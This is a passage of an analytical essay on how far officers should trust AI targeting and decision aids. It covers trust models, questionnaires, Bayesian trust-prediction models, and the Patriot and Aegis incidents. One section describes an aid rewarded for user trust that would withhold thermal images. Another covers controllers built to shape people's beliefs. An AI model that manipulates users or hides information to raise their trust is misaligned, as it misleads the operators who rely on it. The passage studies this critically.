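Finding vehicles counts in the aid's favour under every model, but the models differ in how they classify its disregard of civilians. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define benevolence as goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, here the officer. If a machine can have goodwill, the aid rates quite well on benevolence, since its recommendations help to protect her soldiers. The civilians are outside that relationship, so they matter only under integrity, and only if the officer's own principles include sparing them. An officer who did not care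 about civilians could find the aid entirely trustworthy, although the law of armed conflict would still bind her.

Under Lee and See's model, whether the aid deserves trust depends on what its designers intended. If they built it only to find vehicles and expected someone else to look for civilians, it serves its purpose well, and the mistake is letting it recommend strikes.

The aid's sincerity depends largely on the wording on its screen. "Strike recommended" suggests that the reasons for and against a strike have been weighed. "Launcher found, civilians not assessed" is honest and shows the officer what she still has to check. Wood similarly says that a system that explains its outputs is arguably less trustworthy if it claims an ability it lacks than if it makes no such claim. Better wording could quickly make the aid sincere, but the aid would still not account for civilians.

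### What a single rating hides

Suppose an army compares this aid with a second one in a trial with 100 launchers, 20 of them parked among houses. Both aids find 95 launchers, including 19 of those among the houses. The first recommends striking all 95. The second recommends striking only 76, and asks a person to look at the 19 among the houses before it makes any recommendation on them. An evaluator who counts recommended strikes will conclude that the second aid is less reliable. As Wood points out, a system that strikes less reliably may be the more ethical one if it does so because its designers built in restraint.

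Adding a moral score doesn't help if the evaluator averages it with the performance score. Say that a panel gives the first aid 9 out of 10 for performance trust and 3 for moral trust, and gives the second 6 for each. Both average 6, and a commander who sees only that figure has no reason to prefer either. Averaging also lets an aid make up for ignoring civilians by finding more launchers. The legal rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and finding more targets elsewhere cannot offset such an attack.

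Balis and O'Neill avoid some of this problem by multiplying their trust points, so if trust in any one of them is zero, overall trust is zero. For example, four hypothetical trust points at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average a respectable 0.74, but their product is about 0.07. Multiplying therefore treats a serious failure much more sensibly than averaging does. But it still yields a single number, and a commander who saw only 0.07 could not tell whether the trouble was bad data, which technicians might fix, or a purpose that her country's public would never accept. Balis and O'Neill also require only that overall trust be positive, so a system scoring 0.07 would meet their requirement.

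What makes a machine trustworthy can also depend on the mission. Wood suggests that humanitarian peacekeepers may find a highly lethal drone deeply untrustworthy because it is unlikely to help them, while a regular unit at war with a comparable enemy may trust the same drone for its ability to kill. This contrast is a little too simple, because proportionality binds the regular unit too. If that unit is fighting in a town, it needs somebody to look out for civilians as much as the peacekeepers do, though in an empty desert it may not. How often civilians will be near the targets probably matters more than the type of mission, and so does whether anyone else has the time and information to look for them. If the officer had an hour to study the video, she could judge the surroundings herself and trust the aid only to find the launcher, but if she had two minutes, she would also be relying on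 it to judge the surroundings, which it does not do.

The stakes affect how much trust is enough. Devitt suggests, using illustrative figures, that we might need to trust a brain surgeon to a level of 0.99 but a shop assistant to only 0.65. A robot arm that drops one pepper in ten may be good enough for a farm, but it would not be safe enough to lift children out of a boat. Similarly, a targeting aid that is reliable enough on an empty test range may not be reliable enough in a town, even if its error rate stays the same.

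### Does trust peak at human-level competence?

Devitt proposes that performance trust rises with a machine's competence, peaks when the machine is about as good as a person, and then falls as the machine begins to do things that people cannot follow. She assumes that integrity stays constant and presents the idea as a hypothesis that needs testing.

Devitt's main example is a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo played a move so strange that its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the table. The move was very strong, but he had no way to evaluate it at the time. Devitt then imagines a similar program commanding a platoon. It orders soldiers to a place that makes no sense to them and seems to put their lives or those of civilians at needless risk. She argues that the soldiers should not trust it, even if it is a better commander than a human.

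The platoon example is a poor test of the curve. Soldiers who suspect that an order wastes civilian lives are doubting their commander's integrity, which is supposed to stay constant along the curve. And a claim about what soldiers ought to trust is about trustworthiness, whereas the curve predicts how much trust people will have.

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that trust falls when a machine performs far better than humans. Everett and colleagues report that an AI system's perceived performance is a key predictor of trust in it, and that trust declines quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they think are easy. These findings suggest that errors threaten trust more than excellence does, but they do not settle how people respond to performance far above human level.

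Devitt's explanation for the fall, that people distrust what they cannot understand, is also doubtful. Everett and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether people trust interpretable AI more. Devitt herself observes that people follow Google Maps without knowing or caring how it works. Wood argues that trust has never required transparency, since soldiers trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. On his account, people could judge an opaque system capable and reliable if it worked in every test. They could even call it ethical, in a slightly awkward sense of the word, if it held back whenever targets were unclear or many civilians were at risk.

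Armed forces also rely on machines that outperform people. Balis and O'Neill note that missile and cyber defences have to respond faster than the most experienced operator could. But these machines do a job that people understand, only faster, and the crew will usually know within minutes whether the missile was stopped. The curve is more plausible for a machine whose choices nobody can evaluate even afterwards. A game of Go ends with a score, but a headquarters may wait months to see the effect of a decision, by which time other causes have intervened, and armies fight too rarely to build a long record of results. Commanders might therefore never get the evidence to justify trusting a machine that plans better than they do. If so, trust would depend on whether people can check the results, and the same problem could arise with a machine well below human level.

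Greenberg and Marble argue that a machine that is 99.9 per cent reliable may be worse for trust than a less reliable one. Research on learning shows that when rewards stop, a learned response fades faster if it was rewarded every time than if it was rewarded occasionally. A user who has seen 999 successes may therefore lose her trust at the first failure. The analogy is weak, because the rewards in this research stop altogether, while the machine would go back to succeeding. More convincingly, they advise developers to tell users when and why a system is likely to fail, so that a failure in those conditions is less surprising.

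### Trust or reliance?

Many philosophers would say that all these models misuse the word "trust". In the standard view, as Everett and colleagues summarize it, genuine trust is a relationship between people, and the trusted party must be capable of goodwill or of responding to a commitment. A collapsing shelf may annoy its owner, but it hasn't betrayed her, because it had no attitude towards her books. She only relied on it, just as the officer can only rely on her targeting aid. Calling this reliance "trust" could be dangerous, since an officer who thinks of the aid as a trusted colleague may expect it to care about things nobody built it to consider.

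Greenberg and Marble largely accept this objection. They argue that a machine cannot at present be benevolent or malevolent, or have integrity or be corrupt. That leaves only ability among Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's three grounds for trust, and in a machine ability is little more than predictable performance. They recommend that researchers calibrate reliance instead of trust, by comparing how reliable a person thinks the system is with how reliable it has proved to be.

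This dispute is partly about what the word "trust" means. If it means a willingness to depend on something despite the risk, the officer can trust a machine. Balis and O'Neill knowingly adapt the term in this way, and ordinary speakers seem to agree. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people treat machines, but not whether a machine can have the qualities that would justify moral trust.

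Diplomats have mostly avoided the question by discussing control instead. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, found that relying on trust in a system to behave as desired was "almost absent" from regulatory discussions of autonomous weapons. States have focused on people's ability to make the systems behave in specific ways. This approach works best when people can specify the right behaviour in advance, but armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for situations in which people cannot do that.

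In *Trust but Verify*, Heather Roff and David Danks (2018) argue that trust based on predictability is suitable for artefacts in general but not for truly autonomous weapons, which will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would need the deeper trust they have in one another, which rests on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. In the slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call the first kind "thin" trust and the second "thick". Thin trust requires knowing what the other party will do in familiar conditions, while thick trust requires knowing why, so that a soldier can work out what a comrade will do in a situation that nobody trained for.

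When an autonomous weapon can adapt to new situations and make plans beyond its immediate task, soldiers cannot always predict what it will do, the way they can with a rifle. Nor can they work out its reasons as they would a comrade's, because it has no human beliefs or desires. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for near-future weapons, more autonomy paradoxically means less trust. They suggest three remedies, which an army could combine: a specialist handler for each system, training with the whole unit from boot camp or low-stakes missions onwards, and a development and acquisition process that helps everyone understand the weapon.

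The British teaching cards *Principles into Practice* link Roff and Danks's concerns to JSP 936, whose requirement for continuous assessment is meant to address unpredictability and so foster trust. Repeated assessment can support thin trust, but it is less clear that it supports thick trust, because even a long series of tests covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

Wood's argument about opacity challenges Roff and Danks more directly. If soldiers trust comrades whose minds they cannot see into, they might come to trust a machine in the same way, through long familiarity. Roff and Danks could reply that soldiers interpret their comrades through a shared scheme of reasons, beliefs and desires, which may not fit a machine, particularly one that learns. A soldier who sees a comrade hold fire near a school can guess that he will also hold fire near a hospital, because she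 understands why he did it. A machine might have held fire only because the school had a flat roof. Familiarity would justify thick trust only if users could anticipate how the machine would behave in new cases, which is an empirical question about each system.

### Moral trust in the people responsible

Even if a machine cannot have integrity, people decided what it would take into account. The targeting aid ignores civilians because its designers left them out, or because officials bought it for a task it was never meant to do. The officer can reasonably ask whether those people were careful and honest. Greenberg and Marble allow that a machine can inherit benevolence and integrity from its designers, and Wood describes built-in safeguards as a sign that those who deploy a system sincerely respect the ethics and laws of war. Devitt suggests that integrity may matter in engineers and companies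 but not in the systems they build. No single operator can vouch for every part of a complex machine, so she proposes that people base their trust on groups that have earned it, such as regulators, manufacturers and the teams that run the system.

Balis and O'Neill describe how trust was restored in a simpler machine. When the French Army began to pack parachutes by machine, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The machine's supervisor then had to jump with one chosen at random, which helped restore the users' confidence. This is an anecdote from an interview with a retired French colonel, but a useful one. The rule gave the paratroopers evidence that someone who understood the machine would stake his life on it, and gave the supervisor a strong reason to keep it in order, though the machine packed no better than before.

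The developers of a targeting aid cannot make the same gesture, because people in the town will bear most of the harm if the aid fails. An army could still hold the developers to account for what they tested and disclosed. Knowing the developers also helps people trust a system. In 2022 Balis and O'Neill found high confidence in the decision-support AI then used in British defence, partly because the algorithms were fairly simple and partly because its few users had helped to develop it or knew those who had. They expected this second-hand trust to weaken as AI spread to users who had never met a developer.

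A system that uses machine learning may also acquire behaviour that nobody chose. For example, the developers might intend the aid to avoid all houses, but it might learn from its training images to avoid only those with red roofs. Their good intentions would be no reason to trust it in a town with grey roofs. The officer would need to know whether they had looked for such faults, and whether they kept looking after the aid entered service. Balis and O'Neill recommend a standard of "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the continuing airworthiness that aircraft must maintain. If the developers discovered the fault and said nothing, then even if the aid had found many launchers, the officer would have good reason to distrust everything else they had built.

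## How is trust in a decision aid measured and predicted?

Even if a targeting aid stays trustworthy, an army has to find out whether officers trust it to the right degree. Researchers can ask the officers, watch what they do with the aid's advice, or measure signals from their bodies. These methods often give different results. Some researchers have built mathematical models that predict a person's trust from the machine's track record, and a few have used such predictions to decide how much the machine should explain.

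### Questionnaires

One of the most widely used trust questionnaires is the Jian scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Users rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Some of the statements suit a person better than a machine. An officer who gives a low rating to "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" may mean that her software is honest, or that software cannot be underhanded.

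The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) for defence testing. Wojton and colleagues introduced it in *Initial validation of the trust of automated systems test (TOAST)* (2020). Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". None concerns motives, so TOAST avoids the awkwardness of the Jian scale but omits the moral dimensions of trust that Malle and Ullman describe.

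The statements about understanding are useful because an officer can hardly calibrate her trust without knowing where a system fails. But they record only what she thinks she understands, and she may be wrong. The overall score can also hide the difference between an officer who knows the system well but doubts its performance and one who knows little about it but rates its performance highly. If one officer rates every understanding statement 7 and every performance statement 3, and another rates every understanding statement 3, four performance statements 6 and the fifth 7, both average 4.8. An evaluator should therefore look at the two parts separately.

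Researchers have usually measured trust with a single questionnaire at the end of an experiment, which Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call a "snapshot" view of trust. Two officers may finish with the same score even though one has been gaining trust all week and the other losing it. Asking more often would reveal the difference, but an officer with two minutes to judge a strike has no time to answer nine questions.

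Questionnaires also tend to measure one person's trust in one machine. Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, attribute this to the older view of a human supervising automation in a single context, and are developing an alternative. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that surveys of trust in people or in automation may miss what is specific to teams that combine them.

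*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* assessed teams by combining questionnaires with other evidence, including how crew members talked to one another. It found that higher-performing crews spoke more formally and used more words about perception, such as seeing and hearing. This finding relates speech to performance, not to how much a crew trusted its vehicles.

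### Behaviour and physical signals

Logging what the officer accepts, checks and overrides takes none of her time and records what she does under pressure, but not why she does it. People may rely on a machine because they are bored or because a task is too strenuous to do alone. Agreement can also look like reliance. If the officer had already recognised the launcher on the video, she would have pressed "accept" whatever she thought of the software. Evaluators can distinguish agreement from reliance by asking for her own judgment first, then seeing whether the software's advice changes it, though this takes time and may make her more reluctant to change her mind.

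*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) tested whether TOAST scores match behaviour. Its 294 participants, recruited online rather than from the armed forces, sorted live bullets from empty casings. They could do this themselves or leave it to a program called Helper, which was right 90 per cent of the time for half of them and 60 per cent for the rest. In the final phase they made this choice for four objects at a time, with a penalty for each mistake that varied from 1 to 100 points. The share who took over from Helper rose from 56 per cent to just under 70 per cent as the penalty grew.

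Porter and Fealing then compared final TOAST scores with how strongly participants' choices responded to the penalty, and found almost no correlation (−0.03). TOAST scores did reflect differences in performance. They fell among people who had used the poor Helper for single decisions and held steady among those who had used the good one, but after the final phase they fell in both groups.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence against TOAST than it looks. It concerns how people responded to higher penalties, and frequent and infrequent users of Helper could respond in the same way. Participants who took over could see the object and had practised sorting, so they probably made few mistakes. Leaving the work to Helper mainly saved them effort, and about a third did so even at the highest penalties. In this task, people may therefore have relied on Helper as much out of tedium as out of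 trust. Still, an army that wants to know how its officers will use an aid has good reason to watch them use it, whatever they answer on a questionnaire.

Physical signals can provide continuous evidence of trust without interrupting the operator with questions. Guo and Yang describe studies that inferred trust from brain activity, changes in skin conductance, and where and how long people looked. They object that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. The signals are also ambiguous, because an officer's skin may respond to the rockets rather than to the software. Eye tracking seems the most useful of these for a targeting aid because it can show whether she looked at the video before accepting the aid's recommendation, although she may look directly at a grain trailer without recognizing it.

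### When accepting advice is appropriate

None of these measurements shows whether the officer ought to have relied on the software. The simplest rule is that she should accept its advice when it is more likely than she is to be right in the case at hand. She cannot apply this rule using only an overall accuracy figure. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time in fog, where she is right 80 per cent of the time, she should prefer her own judgment in fog.

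Her decision about the truck has four possible outcomes.

| | The truck is a launcher | The truck is carrying a family |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the recommendation | Correct reliance: the strike stops the rockets | Over-reliance: the strike kills civilians |
| She rejects the recommendation | Under-reliance: the rockets may kill soldiers | Correct rejection: the family lives |

The rule needs adjusting if the two errors are not equally bad. Suppose the officer considers killing the family nine times as bad as missing the launcher. A strike then does less expected harm than holding fire only if she is more than 90 per cent sure of the target. Even if the software is right 85 per cent of the time in such cases and she alone is right 75 per cent of the time, she should reject its recommendation to strike. The law of armed conflict also requires her to do what she feasibly can to verify the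 target, however she weighs the errors.

An officer who follows the rule will still sometimes get a bad result by chance, so evaluators need many cases with known answers to tell whether she relies on the software appropriately.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many decisions have no known answer. They argue that calibration works for "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, the possible states of the world and the goals. It works badly when those are uncertain or when the machine changes what the person wants. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which path is shorter and justifiably trusts its correct answer. But she asked the wrong question, and she is hurt in a storm because the shorter path has no shelter.

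The officer faces both kinds of problem. The rule suits the identification well because someone can check whether the truck is a launcher, at least in a trial. The decision about whether to strike is wider. She might send a second drone or move the soldiers out of range, and the software's recommendation includes neither option. A study that records only "accept" and "reject" would count either action as a rejection, even if it was the best thing she could have done.

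### Predicting trust from a machine's record

If an aid could estimate the officer's trust without questioning her, it could warn her when she seemed to be trusting it too much. Guo and Yang propose a simple way to make that estimate from the machine's successes and failures. They represent trust as a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine its shape: *a*, which represents good experience of the machine, and *b*, which represents bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

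trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting values and the two amounts differ from person to person, and the model estimates them from that person's early reports and from data on earlier users. For most participants in Guo and Yang's data, a failure added more to *b* than a success added to *a*.

For example, an officer might start with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. The software then marks a milk lorry as a launcher. If a failure adds 3 to *b*, her trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62. If each success adds 1 to *a*, she needs twelve in a row to return to 20/25, or 0.80.

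The same error lowers trust less when someone has more experience with the software. An officer who starts with *a* = 80 and *b* = 20 also has trust of 0.80, but one failure lowers it only to 80/103, or 0.78. This smaller drop is realistic, and it is sensible if the software stays the same. But if an update makes the software worse, her long experience will make her slow to notice. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant reliability.

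The model predicts that trust settles at a constant level in the long run. With the illustrative weights above, trust in software that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.75. The lower figure does not necessarily mean undertrust, because the two figures are on different scales. An officer may give failures extra weight because they have more serious consequences, in which case 0.75 could be quite appropriate. The model predicts only how much trust she will report, so it cannot be used to determine how much she should have.

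Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people, who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang gave the model each participant's first ten reports and then one in every ten. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. But they restricted all three models to the detector's record, and one of the older models was designed to use people's behaviour as well.

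The pattern did not hold for some participants, whose trust swung widely from trial to trial, or for four others, who almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. An aid that relied on the model would wrongly estimate the trust of such people, who may be the ones whose trust most needs attention.

The model also requires prompt feedback on whether the machine was right. In a headquarters that feedback may take days, and if the officer rejects a recommendation and the truck drives away, she may never find out. Her record of the software's performance would then come mostly from the recommendations she accepted. Colleagues could supply some of the missing information. *TIP* (2023) extends the beta model to teams, so that one person's trust also changes when a teammate reports how much he trusts the machine. The extension assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully,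 which junior officers may not do if their commander likes the software.

### Trust as a hidden state

Predicting a person's trust is useful to a machine only if the machine can act on the prediction. One method is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of how to act when something important is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The machine estimates that trust, updates the estimate after seeing what the person does, and chooses the action with the best expected results. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes an early version for a robot that clears a table while a person watches. People's trust rose when the robot picked up an object successfully and fell when it failed.

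*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a decision aid that chooses how much explanation to show. Its model classifies a person's trust and workload each as high or low. It infers trust from whether the person follows the advice, and workload from how long the person takes to answer. Both can change with the type of recommendation, the amount of explanation, and whether the previous recommendation was right.

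The model's estimate of a user's trust can change very quickly. In Akash and colleagues' data, people in the high-trust state followed the advice about 98 per cent of the time, and people in the low-trust state rejected it more than 99 per cent of the time. The model starts with an 87 per cent probability that a user has high trust. By Bayes' rule, a single rejection lowers that to about 13 per cent. "Trust" in this model is therefore very close to compliance, and the model can hardly represent an officer who trusts the software but rejects its advice once because she has seen the grain trailer.

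The aid selects an explanation based on two goals, correct decisions and quick ones. More explanation can help a person catch the machine's errors, but it takes longer to read. The designers set how much each goal counts.

### The simulated reconnaissance missions

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from an online experiment in which people searched buildings for gunmen. They analysed data from 196 of the 221 people who completed it, excluding those with implausibly long response times. Each participant carried out three missions of 15 buildings. Before entering each building, participants chose between heavy armour, which made the search take 7 seconds, and light armour, which made it take 3. Anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. Half the buildings contained gunmen.

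A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. It was right 70 per cent of the time, though participants did not know this. In one mission it gave only its finding and recommendation. In another it added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and in a third it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

The thermal images were often the most likely of the three displays to shift people from high trust to low trust. Akash and colleagues see this as a benefit because the images helped people reject bad advice. The images also tended to keep people's workload high.

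In two further experiments, with usable data from 100 and 97 participants, the aid varied its explanations from building to building. Akash and colleagues compared three versions of this adaptive aid, each weighting accuracy and speed differently, with missions that kept one display throughout. Always showing the images produced the best decisions but the slowest answers. The adaptive versions fell between the fullest and barest displays on both measures, so none beat the best fixed display on either. With one version, participants made better decisions than with the sensor bar alone, but answered more slowly. Designers could use the adaptive aid to choose a compromise between accuracy and speed.

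The time penalties in this experiment also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to when to rely on an aid. Light armour takes 3 seconds and heavy armour takes 7, but meeting gunmen in light armour adds 20 seconds, so light armour saves time on average only if the risk of gunmen is below 20 per cent. When the robot recommended light armour, the risk was still 30 per cent, and following the advice would take 9 seconds on average. The robot was right more often than a coin toss, but someone who saw only its recommendation should have worn heavy armour every time. The images were useful because they could make a person confident enough to choose light armour when it was safe.

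This makes the trust estimates harder to interpret. A cautious participant who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would still match its recommendation about half the time. Each time the robot recommended heavy armour, the model would classify her choice as high trust. Akash and colleagues recognise that people were being cautious in these cases, but still describe the result as over-trust.

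Later work suggests that designers must refit such a model for each new task. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also treats trust as a hidden state, but estimates a 94 per cent chance that people begin with low trust, almost the reverse of Akash and colleagues' figure. The researchers suggest that their participants' age or the robot's failures during practice may explain this result. The estimate may also be unreliable because only 16 participants provided usable data.

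The value of explanations varies too. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study of planning with large language models, the correctness of plans affected people's trust, but adding explanations made no significant difference. An explanation can still be useful without raising trust. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, concludes that transparency does not always produce calibrated trust. It proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to the operational risk and the operator's state.

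### Maximising trust instead of calibrating it

Akash and colleagues rewarded their aid for correct and timely decisions rather than for trust. When the robot recommended light armour and its previous advice had been right, the display with the least information kept people's trust highest. An aid rewarded for trust would therefore have withheld the thermal images in these cases, where a mistake led to injury.

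An army could create the same problem without adaptive software by choosing the interface that officers trust most. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations in a trial are right. With the first interface, officers accept 76 of the good recommendations and 18 of the bad ones. With the second, they accept 70 of the good ones and 5 of the bad. The first would have the higher acceptance rate, 94% against 75%, and would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire as well. But its users make 22 errors, compared with 15 for users of the second, and 18 of those errors are strikes on the wrong target, compared with 5.

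Trust repair carries a similar risk. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot that detects an unexpected fall in its owner's trust could try to regain it. This helps if the owner has overreacted to one mistake, but if the robot has become less reliable, the owner is right to trust it less, and an apology or a reassuring explanation would undo a sound judgment. A targeting aid should therefore try to restore trust only when there is evidence that the officer trusts it too little for the conditions.

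Researchers have begun to study machines that deliberately shape what people believe. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a simulation in which people drove alongside a merging autonomous car. The researchers compared a controller that favoured trust, one that favoured influence, and one that adapted between the two. They hypothesised that the adaptive controller could exert the necessary influence without reducing trust or comfort, and asked participants to rate both. Such ratings can show whether people accept a machine's influence, but not whether accepting it is wise.

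Explanations can mislead in the same way. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) advises designers to balance what a system shows so that it neither distracts operators nor leads them to overtrust it. An army could test whether an aid's interface misleads officers by secretly making the aid less accurate during an exercise without live weapons. If officers trusted the aid as much as before, the interface would be misleading them about its accuracy.

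## Do military personnel trust machine advice to the right degree?

The evidence suggests that military personnel sometimes trust machine advice too much and sometimes too little, depending on their training, their procedures and how easily they can check the machine, but this evidence is thin. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real settings. The evidence on armed forces comes largely from accident investigations, a few surveys and interviews, and the services' own trials of software they hope to use.

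### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that use radar to detect and track aircraft and missiles, and guide missiles to intercept them. Each can work at several levels of automation, from the lowest, where a crew member decides whether each radar track is a friend or an enemy, to the highest, where the system identifies a threat and fires unless somebody stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two because the services have used such similar systems so differently.

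The Army's 2002 guidance told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, because they would have very little time to decide whether to engage a ballistic missile. Critics later faulted the training for teaching rote drills instead of judgment. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and crews learned to react quickly and to trust it "without question".

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew fired on the system's recommendation, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18 during the invasion, bringing the deaths from the two incidents to three (Center for a New American Security, 2017). The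 system's mistake about the Tornado probably discouraged the crew from checking it, since people who think a missile is coming at them have good reason to hurry.

In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Those crews had the same formal role as the officer in the opening case, who must accept a strike before it happens. CSET quotes a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is not adequately trained.

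The Navy favoured human judgement on Aegis ships. Several qualified sailors help to identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment used to query an aircraft's identity might be malfunctioning. This scepticism did not necessarily encourage restraint, because the manual also told sailors to assume that the aircraft was an enemy if they got no correct reply and time was short.

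The best-known Aegis disaster happened in 1988, three years before that manual. While fighting Iranian ships, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the crew rejected the system's output, and treats this error as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. CSET says only that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. If the crew misread the display under stress, they may have trusted Aegis completely, and the remedy would be a clearer display rather than more trust.

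The way the software was developed may partly explain both disasters. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the risk of accidents, though he accepts that human error played a part. Official reviews of the Patriot incidents also found several causes. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

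The comparison is good evidence that an organisation's habits influence how its people rely on a machine, because the crews of two similar systems had very different instructions. It cannot show which approach is safer, because the disasters happened 15 years apart in different circumstances, and a fair comparison would also need to count the attacks each service stopped and the aircraft it correctly spared.

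### The general public in nine countries

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in accidents. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

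Participants decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they classified ten more in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The teammate had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

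The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and the results broadly fit. Their model predicts that people with the least background in AI have a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rises to 25 per cent for people with a middling background and falls to 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder.

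This result measures how often people deferred to the AI, not how often they should have. The count of changed answers includes people who followed good advice as well as those who followed bad advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who are more or less guessing have good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The people who knew most about AI relied on it less, but we cannot tell from the curve alone whether they relied on it more wisely.

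### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable members of the public |
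|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed incorrect AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aeroplane to check the advice. Kahn and colleagues also estimated that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences in age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI. The two groups reported nearly the same trust in AI, so a questionnaire would not have predicted this difference in reliance.

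The figures in the last row probably overstate how often both groups rejected good advice. They are close to half for each group, and Kahn and colleagues describe them as algorithm aversion, but they probably include many people who had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues say that the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet it includes 516 rounds for the cadets. That is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the cadets should have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice, and the cadets kept their answers in 229 of those. Even if they had guessed every time, they would have started with the correct answer in about 129. Most of the apparent rejections are therefore probably cases in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

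The finding on incorrect advice is stronger, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in warfighting and AI may have helped, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, and someone who can see that the wings are the wrong shape can reject an algorithm's wrong answer without special training. Five practice pictures are too few to adjust for this skill precisely. The members of the public also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

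Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions of testing. The cadets' response was sensible, but the description had no connection with accuracy in this experiment, because Kahn and colleagues randomized whether the advice was correct. Officers who rely on a supplier's account of its tests will trust a system to the right degree only if that account is true.

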